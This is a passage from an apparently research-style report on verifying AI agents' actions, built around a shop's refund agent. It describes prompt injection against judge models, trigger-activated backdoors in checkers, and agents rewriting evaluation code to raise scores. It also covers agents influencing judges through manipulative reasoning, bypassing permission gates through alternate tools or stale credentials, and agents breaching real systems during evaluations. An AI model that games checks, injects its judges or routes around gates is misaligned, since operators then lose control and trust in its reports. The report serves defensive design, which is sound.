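A checkpoint is a signed statement of the log's entry count and last digest, such as "3 entries, e04b". An auditor who holds it can detect both a deleted tail and a rewritten chain. Farley stresses that the checkpoint has to be somewhere the log's operator can't later change it, since anyone who can delete the entries could otherwise delete the checkpoint too.

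The timing of checkpoints also matters. If the shop publishes them at 11:30 and 12:30, the manager can rewrite the log at 12:10 and the next checkpoint will confirm the false version. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a preprint on robots controlled by language models, suggests a checkpoint after every privileged action in high-risk settings. It would be sensible for the shop to publish one after any change to the refund limit.

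A dishonest operator could also keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to the bank, each with its own matching checkpoints. *NovaFabric* (2026), a preprint on records of agent runs, counters this with independent witnesses, who all sign a checkpoint before anyone accepts it. A witness who has already signed "3 entries, e04b" can refuse to sign a different digest for the same three entries. But the witnesses see only digests, so they can't tell whether an entry is true or whether the operator left something out before computing the first digest.

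A chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. *Mandato* claims that an auditor with the log and its checkpoints can verify completeness without trusting the operator. That is true for entries the checkpoints cover, but not for a decision that was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a preprint on a similar system, is more careful and lists completeness as a non-goal.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that no sound procedure can conclude that all of an agent's actions complied with the policy by reading only the log, its signatures and its checkpoints. Even if every recorded action complied, the agent could have taken a forbidden action and left it out, and the log, signatures and checkpoints would be identical to those of an agent that hadn't.

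Zhao's remedy is a second record written by someone the audited party doesn't control. For refunds, this could be the payment provider's statement. The shop would check that every payment has a log entry and that every refund logged as successful has a payment. In Zhao's constructed example, a signed log of three emails verifies, but the mail gateway shows four. The mismatch doesn't settle who sent the fourth, because people and the agent could use the same account. Zhao also cites a preprint describing a test in which 28 omissions and fabrications were injected into the log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside flagged all 28. The payment provider's statement would show the 4,000 euros but not the change of limit, which needs a separate outside record.

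### Replacing the checker

Someone can change the component that applies the policy without changing the policy itself. Suppose the shop adds a language model to read complaints and judge whether the damage is plausible. A new model version, an extra line in its prompt or a higher cut-off for suspicion can each turn an "escalate" into an "allow", and the log entry would still show policy digest A.

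Testing the checker's answers is a poor way to find such changes. In the preprint *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) altered one part of a language-model system at a time: the model, the prompt, the tool descriptions, the retrieved documents, the supporting software or the code that processes the output. They scored 7,560 outputs on invented tasks, some of which asked for an allow or deny decision. Fixed rules accepted 88.6 percent of the outputs from altered systems, a small language model 89.3 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano 94.1 percent.

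Su and colleagues conclude that stronger judges are worse at detecting altered systems, but their results only partly support this. GPT-5-nano was more lenient than the fixed rules towards the unaltered system as well as the altered ones. The gap in acceptance rates between unaltered and altered systems was 9.0 percentage points for the fixed rules, 10.6 for the small model and 5.6 for GPT-5-nano, so it didn't shrink steadily as the judges got stronger. Many of the altered systems' answers were also correct, so a judge assessing answer quality was right to accept them.

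Their dormant alteration is more worrying. It was an instruction added to the prompt that took effect only when the input contained a certain trigger. On ordinary tasks, one altered model made exactly the same decisions as before. On 58 inputs with the trigger, 81 percent of its outputs were harmful, and the rate ranged from 48 to 100 percent across three models. In the shop, a checker altered this way could pass every monthly accuracy test and still approve any complaint that contained an agreed phrase.

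A bound in the preprint explains why more testing may not help. Let ε be the average difference between the original and altered systems' output distributions on the test inputs, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. With *N* random samples, a test's chance of flagging the altered system is at most *N*ε higher than its chance of flagging the original. If the trigger never occurs among the test inputs, ε is 0, and the test is no more likely to flag the altered system than the original, however many samples it uses.

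Comparing digests of the components detects a change without any test inputs. Su and colleagues compared the running system with a list of expected digests and detected all six kinds of alteration. This was by design, because each one changed a component on the list. The comparison missed changes to the sampling temperature (how random the model's choice of words is) and the template that wraps each message, which were not on the list, although these changes altered 33 and 78 percent of the outputs, respectively. It also flagged a harmless rewording of the prompt, so a person has to review each mismatch.

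The shop should therefore log digests of the model, the full prompt, the cut-offs and sampling settings, and the code that turns the model's answer into a verdict, next to the policy digest. Su and colleagues did not test attackers who can forge the list itself. If another company hosts the model, the shop can't compute a digest of it and has to trust the version name. Su and colleagues cite earlier research in which a commercial service's behaviour changed substantially within months while its version name stayed the same.

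### Evaluation code that the judged system can edit

Sometimes the system being checked can edit the checker. This happens when developers ask an AI agent to improve a machine-learning model and leave the program that scores the model in the agent's working folder. The agent can then raise the score by improving the model or by rewriting the scoring program.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, built a benchmark for this with three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. They used two small language models, TinyLlama and a Qwen model, and tested two ways to cheat. One was tampering with the evaluator, and the other was reading the held-out test data during training. Scripted attacks, which tried both in each of 120 runs per model and setting, had the same success rates with both models:

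| Protection | Evaluator tampering | Reading test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Locked evaluator | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

"Locked" means the benchmark computes the score with a clean copy of the evaluation code kept outside the folder, so the agent's edits do not affect it.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents with an ordinary instruction to improve the score and no mention of cheating, in 240 runs per model and setting. The agents tried to change the evaluator in half of the runs, and succeeded in half of the runs in settings where it was editable. Locking it reduced successful tampering to zero. The figure of one half pools two agent designs with equal numbers of runs, so it would be the same if one design always made the edit and the other never did. Any change to the evaluation program or its reporting counted as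 an attempt, whatever the reason for it. The researchers warn against generalising to other agents.

Locking the evaluator increased the median running time by 25 to 31 percent with these agents. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the two protections together added about 2 percent. None of the agents in the unscripted runs appeared to read the test data, but the file monitoring could miss reads by separate programs that the agents started.

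Even with a clean copy of the files, a program that runs in the same process as the code scoring it can replace the scoring functions in memory or print a result in the evaluator's name, according to *AgentDiscover* (2026), a preprint on agents that search for better programs. The paper's system runs the program separately, accepts only its proposed solution and computes the score in a process the program never enters. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, guidance from a US government centre for AI testing, advises evaluators to keep agents from editing the files used in scoring. It cites SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that typically restores its tests to their original state before scoring.

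Undetected tampering can outlast a single run if agents modify their own surrounding software. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026), another preprint, notes that later versions inherit the changed components, so the damage can accumulate.

### Watching for policy edits

Operators can also have software alert them when someone changes or deletes a policy. Elastic, a security software maker, publishes a detection rule called *AWS Bedrock Automated Reasoning Safety Policy Tampering* for Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models. Bedrock's "Automated Reasoning" policies check a model's output against formal rules. Every five minutes, the detection rule searches CloudTrail, Amazon's log of administrative calls, for calls that delete such a policy, update it or update its annotations. It rates each match as medium severity, with a risk score of 47.

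The detection rule doesn't determine whether an edit loosened the policy, so an analyst has to look up who made the change, compare it with approved change requests and read what changed. Planned maintenance and automatic deployments cause false alarms. If nobody authorised the edit, Elastic advises restoring the old policy, revoking any credentials that may be compromised, and limiting edit rights to a few administrators whose changes need approval.

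Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* detects when someone turns off or changes the logging of model calls. Elastic rates it high severity, with a risk score of 73, because this can disable every detection that depends on the log. For the policy rule, Elastic says operators can exempt known automation accounts that cause recurring noise. An attacker who takes over an exempt account can edit policies without triggering the alarm. Failed attempts don't trigger it either, because the rule matches only successful calls.

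A similar rule for the shop's refund policy would catch both of the manager's edits, but probably too late. If it ran at 11:56 and again at 12:01, the first alert would come a minute after the 4,000 euros had left. The shop could delay any increase in the limit by an hour, which would give someone time to read the alert and cancel the change.

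## Can the material being judged influence or forge its own verdict?

The shop's language model reads text written by the customer when it judges whether the damage is plausible, so a customer who wants an undeserved refund may not need access to the network, the policy or the log. If the wording makes the model return "allow", checking the signature, the digests and the log reveals nothing wrong.

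The underlying flaw is that the checker takes its decisive evidence from text the judged party wrote. A language model may treat the complaint as an instruction, a program may misread the verdict in the model's answer, or a simple keyword rule may match words in the complaint.

### Complaints that act as instructions

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), a preprint on flaws in agent benchmarks, describes a prompt injection vulnerability in WebArena, which tests agents on websites. For some tasks, WebArena's software pastes the agent's final answer into the grading model's prompt without separating it from the grading instructions. One grading call decides the whole task, so a single successful injection is enough to pass it.

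Success rates vary with the model and the attack. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that injections prepared on a small open model worked against GPT-4 in 79 percent of cases and against Claude 3 Sonnet in 88 percent, but both models are now old. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer judges (models that assess other systems' output) with instructions to ignore claims about grading. The judges that generate text largely ignored those claims. One of them, Anthropic's Haiku, even became more accurate when the answers contained a planted evaluator's note, rising from 74.6 to 88.1 percent, apparently because it treated the note as a sign of a bad answer.

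Fake citations worked better, altering about 30 percent of the verdicts of every text-generating judge in the test without changing the substance of the answers. An instruction to ignore claims about grading doesn't cover citations, and a customer in the shop could likewise invent a consumer-protection ruling. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes attacks that give commands, which filters recognise by their command words, from attacks that work through content. Its strongest attack, which adapted to the judge, succeeded in up to 73.8 percent of attempts, so resistance to a fixed set of planted notes is weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker.

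Agents can also influence a judge by how they describe their work. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), when an agent wrote confident, manipulative reasoning, two judges overestimated its success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points. Ordinary reports seem to do less harm. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared judges' verdicts on software fixes with and without the agent's closing message, in a randomised test with 2,100 combinations of agent and problem. Among fixes that failed their tests, the message changed the acceptance rate by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 percentage points for three judges, and the confidence intervals rule out an increase of more than about 3.5 points. These agents were not trying to deceive the judge, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

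An agent may learn to influence its own verdict without anyone intending it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a model trained to score well with a judge. The model began to produce many injection attempts and repeatedly praise its own answers.

### Reading the verdict out of prose

Even if the complaint does not influence the model, a program still has to turn the model's answer into "allow", "deny" or "escalate". *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, extracts verdicts in six steps. It first looks for a verdict in a marked box, and if every other step fails, it takes the last occurrence of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text. If the shop's program fell back on the same rule, the model could write that it was escalating the case and then quote the customer's claim that a manager had agreed to allow the refund.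 The program would then return "allow" because that word came last.

Taking the first match is no safer, because the model may summarise the complaint before it gives its verdict. The program in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) first looks for the first quoted value of a verdict field anywhere in the output, and can fall back on free text. None of the study's 9,060 verdicts required this fallback, but the researchers kept only digests of the raw answers, so nobody can check the same answers with a stricter program. *Context Over Content* (2026) reads safety verdicts by keyword, with three fallbacks, the last of which asks another language model.

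The method of reading a verdict from an answer rarely matters for ordinary answers. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) used three language models to reread answers about whether program code was vulnerable. When a typical model had written the answers, the rereaders agreed with its verdict line at least 96.8 percent of the time. Agreement fell to between 63 and 66 percent for one modified model whose text and verdict line often conflicted, which is the kind of conflict an attacker would try to create.

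*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges, reads verdicts more strictly. It treats missing, ambiguous or conflicting verdicts as invalid and never infers one from free text. The shop could have its model fill in one field with one of three permitted values and escalate anything else. This prevents the misreading, but if the complaint has influenced the model's decision, the model will still enter "allow" in that field.

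### Rules that look for markers

A fixed rule can be much easier to fool than a language model, even though it seems safer because it can't follow an instruction. Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) found this in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, a September preprint on software that probes websites for security holes and decides from the site's response whether a probe succeeded. The software treats a language model's judgement as an opinion, but reports a hole as "confirmed by observation" when a fixed rule finds proof in the response. Fujiyama and Shamim asked whether someone who controls the response could obtain that label for a hole that doesn't exist.

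Their attacker can write the text of the response and choose its status code and headers. The software has 15 confirmation mechanisms, and the attacker could forge nine of them. Two questions predicted which ones:

- *R* = 1 if data that the attacker controls reach the decision, and 0 otherwise.
- *K* = 1 if the attacker can know the value that decides it, and 0 otherwise.

A mechanism is forgeable when *G* = *R* × *K* = 1. A rule that searches the response for the names of sensitive fields has *G* = 1, because the attacker can write those names. A rule that looks for a random value known only to the tester has *K* = 0. *R* is 0 if the software waits for a signal at its own server, or changes a record and reads it back independently. The number of items on a rule's list made no difference. One mechanism with 14 markers withstood attack, while another with a single time limit failed.

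Because Fujiyama and Shamim had derived the criterion from these 15 mechanisms, they tested it on 16 others from six further modules. They fixed their predictions with a digest before writing any attack. Under their original assumptions about the attacker, 13 of the 16 predictions were right. After one wrong prediction, they allowed the attacker to insert a line break and applied this new assumption to all seven mechanisms in that module. With that change, all 16 predictions were right, with 12 mechanisms forgeable and four not.

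Fujiyama and Shamim then tested a public collection of 11,137 scanner templates by 1,611 contributors, which contain 12,203 confirmation mechanisms. They removed 121 that fired on a harmless page, 1,102 that gave the attack nothing to write to and 55 that they couldn't evaluate. Of the remaining 10,925, they forged 10,325 and failed to forge 15, while the other 585 were out of the attack's reach. They give the criterion's accuracy as 99.9 percent. However, the criterion is correct by definition for those 585, so its accuracy is only really tested on the 10,340 mechanisms marked as forgeable. They tested the written specifications and didn't run any template against a live site.

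### How much text an attacker needs

Fujiyama and Shamim compared rules with judges by varying the share of the response that the attacker could write. They used 147 responses that every checker had correctly rejected. The rule broke when the attacker controlled 2 percent of the text, about six characters in a typical response. Three of the eight judges never broke, and the other five broke at a median of 50 percent, or about 157 characters.

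Those three faced a fixed list of attacks. One of them also faced an attacker who adapted to each case in a smaller test, and the attacker succeeded in eight of 12 cases. In that test, the attacker needed a median of 20 to 79 characters to defeat four judges, and three to defeat the simplest rules.

Rewriting the rule didn't solve the problem. Fujiyama and Shamim built six versions of a check for sensitive data that a site shows to people who haven't logged in, and all six rely on data that the attacker can write. The two that search for words failed in 88 percent of attacks, because a word search can't separate a disclosure from a sentence denying one. Two others parse the structure of the response, and adding a field defeated them in 80 percent of cases. The last two look for values shaped like passwords or keys. Misleading sentences didn't affect them, but they raised false alarms on 79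 and 66 percent of unaltered responses.

Nor did a panel of judges offer an easy way out:

| Checker | Genuine findings confirmed | Attacks confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 100% | 97% |
| Most easily deceived single judge | 97% | 29% |
| Most resistant single judge | 61% | 0% |
| Majority of six judges | 55% | 6% |
| Rule first, then the panel | 100% | 99% |

The combination in the last row confirms a finding if either part does, so an attacker only has to fool one of them. Requiring both to agree was more robust but confirmed no findings on this data. The panel's verdict also depended on its membership. Asking the same panel twice changed 0.3 percent of verdicts, whereas replacing members changed the verdict in six of 34 cases. An operator who tests a panel only by repeating questions won't notice the effect of membership.

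### Moving the decisive value out of reach

Fujiyama and Shamim's defence gives priority to evidence that the attacker can't write. It confirms a finding only if at least one mechanism the attacker can't reach fires, or at least two mechanisms the attacker could forge agree. Across 1,932 attacked responses, this reduced the attacker's success rate from 97 percent to 0.

The hardened policy confirmed only 18 percent of the 39 findings that the original mechanisms had confirmed. Each finding had set off a single mechanism, so most had nothing to corroborate them. The starting figure of 100 percent overstates the original mechanisms' performance, because they had supplied the labels. The hardened policy lost no confirmations on five findings constructed by hand.

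A third verdict, escalation to a person, recovers the lost findings. The software escalates when some mechanism fires but the hardened policy doesn't confirm the finding. Attack success stays at 0, and all 39 findings are either confirmed or escalated. The policy also escalated 97 percent of the attacked responses and none of 27 clean ones. Fujiyama and Shamim conclude that escalation takes up people's time only during an attack, but by their own figures, the 82 percent of genuine findings that lost their automatic confirmation need a person too. An attacker can also flood the queue with forged findings.

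The zero result covers only the attacks that were tried. An attacker who satisfies two forgeable mechanisms at once would meet the policy's second condition. A stricter version that accepts only mechanisms an attacker cannot reach prevents this, but it confirmed none of the 39 findings.

The defence also assumes that the attacker can alter responses but doesn't run the site. A hostile site receives the tester's random value and the address for the return signal as part of the probe. Such a site could defeat every mechanism in the public collection.

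The exact rates may not hold elsewhere. 84 percent of the evidence came from one application, and the eight judges in the comparison were open models with 6.7 to 16 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Shamim works for the company that makes the software, and Fujiyama is an unpaid volunteer there.

### From security scans to refunds

The useful part for policy checks is the question of who could have written the data that decide the verdict. A developer can answer it by reading the code, before anyone attempts an attack. For the shop, the answers might look like this:

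| Fact behind the verdict | Source the customer can write | Source the customer can't write |
|---|---|---|
| Which card paid | The card named in the complaint | The payment provider's record |
| The kettle arrived broken | The description and the photo | An inspection of the returned kettle |
| A manager approved an exception | A sentence in the message | The decision point's approval record |

Under this criterion, the rule engine from the start of the report is sound because it takes the amount from the refund order and the card from the payment record. Its fixed logic alone wouldn't protect it. If the shop's code copied the card number from the complaint, a customer could direct the money to any card.

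The shop faces the equivalent of the hostile site if it confirms a manager's approval by calling a number given in the complaint, because the customer then controls the supposedly independent source.

Forum posts are harder because the policy applies to the post itself, so the forum can't replace the author's text with another source. Its checker can still ignore anything in the post about how to judge it, and get facts such as the author's age from the account record. If an author disguises a violation and the checker misses it, that is an ordinary misclassification, which the scanning study didn't test.

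### A rationale that never decides

In Saha's protocol, every request includes a rationale, such as "customer reports a broken kettle". A language model usually writes this rationale, and a prompt injection may have influenced it. Saha therefore requires the decision point to record the rationale as evidence but never use it as input to the decision, because "the initiator must gain nothing by saying the right words".

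Anthropic applies a similar idea in its coding agent, Claude Code. In the agent's "auto mode", a language model checks proposed actions in place of a person. According to Backslash Security, a security vendor, this checker receives only the user's messages and the proposed tool call, so the agent's reasoning can't sway the verdict. Anthropic also scans files, web pages and other tool outputs for injections before the agent reads them, and adds a warning to suspicious ones. Anthropic made auto mode the default for all new sessions on three subscription plans from 14 August 2026, unless the user had chosen another default, according to its announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

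Copying this arrangement directly would not protect the shop. In Claude Code, the user is normally the person whose wishes the agent should follow, but the shop's user is the customer, who may be the attacker. The shop's checker would also have to treat the customer's messages as claims.

An agent's statement can still be useful if software can check it. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) has the agent fill in a structured claim that names the policy basis and the evidence for an action, and a server compares the claim with its own current records. If the evidence has changed since the agent read it, the server denies the action. If evidence is missing or the agent says it is unsure, the action goes to review. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) likewise replaces the written explanation with a structured record of the proposed change, the current state, the policy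 basis, the risk and the limits of the permission. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) judges an agent by the identity its connection has proved and ignores the name the agent gives.

### Evidence that the decision point fetches itself

Saha also distinguishes evidence claims from evidence references. A claim such as "The carrier confirmed the damage" rests only on the requester's word. A reference identifies a particular carrier report and includes its digest, so the decision point can fetch the report and verify it. The policy then evaluates the result of that verification, not whether a reference is present.

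Saha requires the log to distinguish three results: a genuine report that supports the claim, a genuine report that contradicts it, and a report the decision point couldn't retrieve. If the log merged the last two, a reviewer could mistake a carrier outage for dishonesty by the customer.

A genuine report can still belong to another case, and a carrier's signature on a general statement does not rule this out. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) addresses this by giving every intended action an identifier. In its example, an agent needs signed statements from the test system, the code reviewers and the security scanner before it can deploy new software, and each statement must contain the identifier of that release. The decision point rejects the request if a statement has expired, and only data from verified statements reach the policy.

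A language model can work under a similar restriction. In *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026), a model checks one requirement at a time against numbered records and must cite the ones it relied on. If it returns a definite verdict without valid retrieved evidence, the software changes the verdict to "unknown". This stops the model from accepting an unsupported claim, but it could still misread a genuine record.

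Verification also has limits, even with signatures. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a recorded approval doesn't establish actual authorisation. For example, the record of a manager approving a refund may be genuine even if the manager had no authority to approve it.

### Forged, stale and excessive evidence in VeriWeave Govern

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, a preprint, built a decision point around such evidence checks and tested what happens when an agent supplies bad evidence. Each rule lists the types of evidence that it requires. The system scores every item on features such as the authority of its source, whether it is current, its signature and any contradictions, and it rejects items below a threshold. It then applies a fixed order:

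1. Deny if any matching rule denies the action.
2. Otherwise escalate if a matching rule requires a person, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches.
3. Otherwise allow.

If the shop's policy required an inspection report, a customer couldn't meet that requirement with photos, no matter how many they attached. A forged or outdated report would fail the scoring step, and the refund request would go to a person. Removing evidence can't turn an "escalate" into an "allow" either.

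Mohsenzadegan and colleagues ran their main test on 60,000 synthetic cases in five business areas. The attacks included stale evidence, forged signature data, floods of documents and contradictory sources. Others presented unreliable material in policy language or asked for an older version of the policy. The full system returned the expected verdict in 98.9 percent of cases and never allowed an action that it should have stopped. When they switched off the evidence requirement, 57 percent of the attacks succeeded. Without the rule that escalates unknown actions, 14 percent succeeded, and without the contradiction check, 0.7 percent did.

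The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because the evidence and review rules that the system enforces also determined the benchmark's correct answers. The test therefore mainly shows that the software implements its design. The researchers also assume that the evidence sources, signing keys and policy store are trustworthy, so a carrier's compromised database could supply false reports that pass every check.

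A second test compared VeriWeave with two people who independently labelled 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian law and agreed on every one. VeriWeave again allowed nothing that they would have stopped, but it escalated 30 cases, or 20 percent of the total, that they would have allowed. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that many needless reviews can lead teams to approve cases mechanically or bypass the check.

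## How can an action go ahead without a valid check?

A correct verdict protects the shop only if the system holds the payment until the verdict arrives. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation, which means that every route to an effect must pass through an enforcement point. It is Anderson's "always invoked" condition, and it applies to the effect, here money leaving the account, whichever tool, script or background job causes it.

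A flaw in Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, let visitors skip permission checks. Many sites used its "middleware", code that runs before a page loads, to check whether a visitor was allowed to see the page. Next.js added a special header to some of its own internal requests so that the middleware wouldn't call itself endlessly. It also accepted that header from outside, so a visitor who sent it could skip the middleware, including the permission check. The developers published a security advisory in March 2025 (CVE-2025-29927) and fixed the flaw in versions 14.2.25 and 15.2.3, among others. They told sites that couldn't update to block outside requests carrying the header. Even flawless permission rules in the middleware couldn't prevent the bypass, but a second check next to the data would still have worked.

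### Other routes to the same effect

Saha warns that a general tool, such as an HTTP client that can send requests to any web address, can have effects that its name doesn't indicate. Suppose the support agent has a payment tool behind the enforcement point, a web client for tracking parcels, and a copy of the payment provider's key. The agent can order a refund through the web client, and the decision point never checks the refund. *Metis* (Yu, 2026), a preprint on software that runs agents, cites a study that found the same weakness in Claude Code's permission gate, where tools with different checks could produce equivalent effects.

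According to the preprint *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a program can also avoid the check by writing files through a helper program, contacting a service through a different client, or running code while installing a software package. The preprint's security claim excludes any effect that can be produced without going through the gate. Another preprint, *ZeroGate* (2026), lists retries, other credentials, subprocesses and background workers as further ways around a gate.

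Closing these routes one by one is slow, and missing just one allows a bypass. Letting only the enforcement point hold the payment key is safer. The web client can then still contact the payment provider, but the provider will refuse the refund. A firewall that lets the agent's machine reach only approved addresses adds a second barrier. Test environments need the same care. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as METR reported in August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency.

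An agent can use old credentials to get around a check. Microsoft notes that its toolkit doesn't observe or revoke credentials that an agent keeps from one task to the next. A key that the agent received for a stock order on Monday may therefore still work when it handles a complaint on Tuesday.

An agent can also hand work to a helper agent. In Yu's software, the helper gets a copy of its parent's permission gate and a shorter list of tools. In a test, these two protections together blocked the forbidden effect and hid all five tools the helper could have used to evade the restriction. When Yu removed both, the effect went through and the tools reappeared.

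*Governed MCP* (2026), a preprint on a policy gateway inside an operating system, reports 59 paths from agents to the system, 43 of which pass through a check. It also claims that the gateway covers every function with side effects, which can be true only if the other 16 paths have no side effects.

*ZeroGate* recommends testing more directly by calling the destination with the agent's actual credentials, then stopping the gate and checking whether another worker can still perform the action. The shop could switch off its decision point and try to refund one cent. If the refund goes through, there is an open route, but a refusal rules out only the route the shop tried.

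### Actions that run while approval is pending

Even with an approval step, part of an agent's plan can run too early. Suppose the agent proposes a 140-euro refund, which needs a manager's approval, and in the same step proposes an email telling the customer that the money is on its way. The software pauses the refund but may send the email during the pause. If the manager then rejects the refund, the customer may have already read that it is coming.

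In the preprint *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks for this kind of leak. The five that offer approval before execution all leaked: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The sixth, CrewAI, offers review only after the action. Khan also found that some actions took effect after someone cancelled the run, and others finished after the software reported a timeout.

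These test programs used no language model, so they show that the leaks exist but not how often they occur. When live models ran the unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked, including every run in which the model proposed the risky combination of actions. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the models made their changes one at a time, so the leak did not occur. A prompt injection could trigger it reliably. Khan describes a mismatch between what operators expect and what the frameworks do, and leaves open whether each case is a bug or a design choice.

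Khan's remedy is a separate program, SoundGate, that must approve every effect before it happens. It holds the effects of a paused run until someone decides, and discards them after a rejection or cancellation. SoundGate blocked every violation that Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. It still needs complete mediation, because it can't block an effect that doesn't go through it. Yu's runtime takes a narrower approach. If any proposed action in a batch needs approval, the runtime settles all the open questions before it starts any of the actions.

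### Microsoft's four configuration gaps

An enforcement point can also be present and do nothing. Microsoft documents four such configurations of its Agent Governance Toolkit, which the security firm Periculo found in an external test:

| Configuration gap | What happens | Microsoft's mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| No policies loaded | The default is "allow", so every action passes | Always load the policy files, and use strict mode in production |
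| Permissive mode in production | The mode allows all actions by default | Keep it for development and testing |
| Tool aliasing | A tool registered under an unexpected name escapes rules tied to the usual name | Use strict mode, and write rules with name patterns instead of exact names |
| Import-only governance | A program includes the toolkit but sets no policies, so it only appears to be under control | Run the toolkit's diagnostic commands to see what it enforces |

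Strict mode denies any action that no rule allows, which handles most of the cases listed. An empty policy then stops all refunds, and someone will notice within minutes. If the default is "allow", an empty policy lets every refund through and nothing appears to be wrong.

Name patterns are a weaker remedy. A pattern that covers every tool whose name begins with "refund" misses "issue_credit", which also pays the customer. With strict mode on, the system blocks "issue_credit" until someone writes a rule for it, but that person may not realise that it moves money. The shop should therefore set limits by effect, so that the same rules cover every tool that pays customers. Someone can also change what a tool does without changing its name. The gateway in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a preprint on agents that manage servers, records a digest of each tool's description and input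 format when someone approves the tool, which makes later changes to either visible.

Test modes let an operator try a new policy on real traffic without blocking anyone, but they become dangerous when nobody switches them off. *An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, defines three modes. In "enforce", the enforcement point obeys the verdict; in "warn", the caller may ignore it; and in "observe", the enforcement point only records what it would have done. The draft requires a separate field for the decision the enforcement point would have enforced, and forbids it from claiming in "observe" that it enforced anything. Without that separation, the shop's log could show "deny" for a 400-euro refund that the customer received.

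A program that observes payments may sit beside the payment route, unable to stop them, so switching its mode to "enforce" doesn't prove that the check works. *ZeroGate* therefore advises operators to test the actual arrangement of programs and credentials when they move from observing to enforcing.

Controls can also weaken gradually. The preprint *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from financial services of agents that began as advisers. Staff relaxed the confirmation requirements step by step until the agents were taking high-risk actions under rules written for a cautious pilot project.

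### Access to a tool and authority for a call

The agent can call the refund tool because it needs the tool for genuine complaints. Being able to call the tool doesn't mean the agent may send 90 euros to a particular card for a particular order. In the preprint *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, independent researcher Mellafe Zuvic (2026) calls control over which tools an agent can call "capability gating" and control over each concrete call "per-call authorization".

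Without per-call authorization, the agent can become a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority by someone who lacks that authority. The customer can't order payments, but the agent can. If the complaint leads the agent to name a stranger's card, the framework checks only that the tool is on the permitted list and that the card number has the right format, then pays. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a service are running. Setting the number to zero shuts the service down. A list of permitted tools can't prevent this because the harm comes from the argument passed to the tool.

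Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which are used to build agents. All three restrict which tools an agent can use, but by default none of them checks the specific values in a call against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. Stripe's toolkit also lets a developer restrict what its key can do, but within those limits it passes on the amount and customer that the model supplied. Stripe's servers may apply further checks, which the audit didn't cover. Developers can add the missing check, so Mellafe Zuvic describes the gap as an unsafe default and doesn't claim that any of the products has a vulnerability.

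A demonstration used LangChain with a simulated shop and a fixed model output that tried to redirect the shop's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain carried out the change. With Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, in front of the tool, the identical call failed. ScopeGate applies these checks in order:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Restricted arguments, such as the account, must have an approved value.
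3. For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If the tool requires a reference number to prevent duplicates, trusted software must have supplied one.
5. ScopeGate denies everything that fails a check, and everything that causes an error.

The operator must set the approved values, and the model must not be able to change them. If the agent could add cards to the approved list, the text that corrupted the call could also corrupt the list.

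ScopeGate stopped all 48 prepared attacks in its test suite. A language model that saw the reasons for each denial then made 40 attempts to get round it. Of these, 29 were unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate denied them all. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test. The numbers are small, and ScopeGate's author wrote the suite. Even if the 29 calls were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10 percent. The suite did expose a bug in an earlier version, which accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount because the test for exceeding the ceiling was always false for that value.

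How often such a control is needed depends on the model. In a companion test, Mellafe Zuvic measured how often models attempted an unauthorised call when an injected text presented it as part of the user's task. The average was 60 percent for 12 cheaper models and 19 percent for 15 leading ones, with individual models ranging from 0 to 100 percent. A shop that uses a cheap model for routine complaints may therefore rely more on the check.

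According to Joshi and colleagues, the US agencies CISA and NSA and their allied counterparts recommend evaluating the policy at every call, because the arguments of later calls aren't known when the agent starts. Even when every call is checked, ScopeGate's ceiling applies to each refund separately, so it would allow any number of refunds just below the limit.

### Ten refunds of 95 euros

Suppose a fraudster submits ten refund claims for 95 euros each, 950 euros in all. Each claim is under the 100-euro limit, but a shared daily budget of 500 euros stops the sixth, which would raise the total from 475 to 570 euros.

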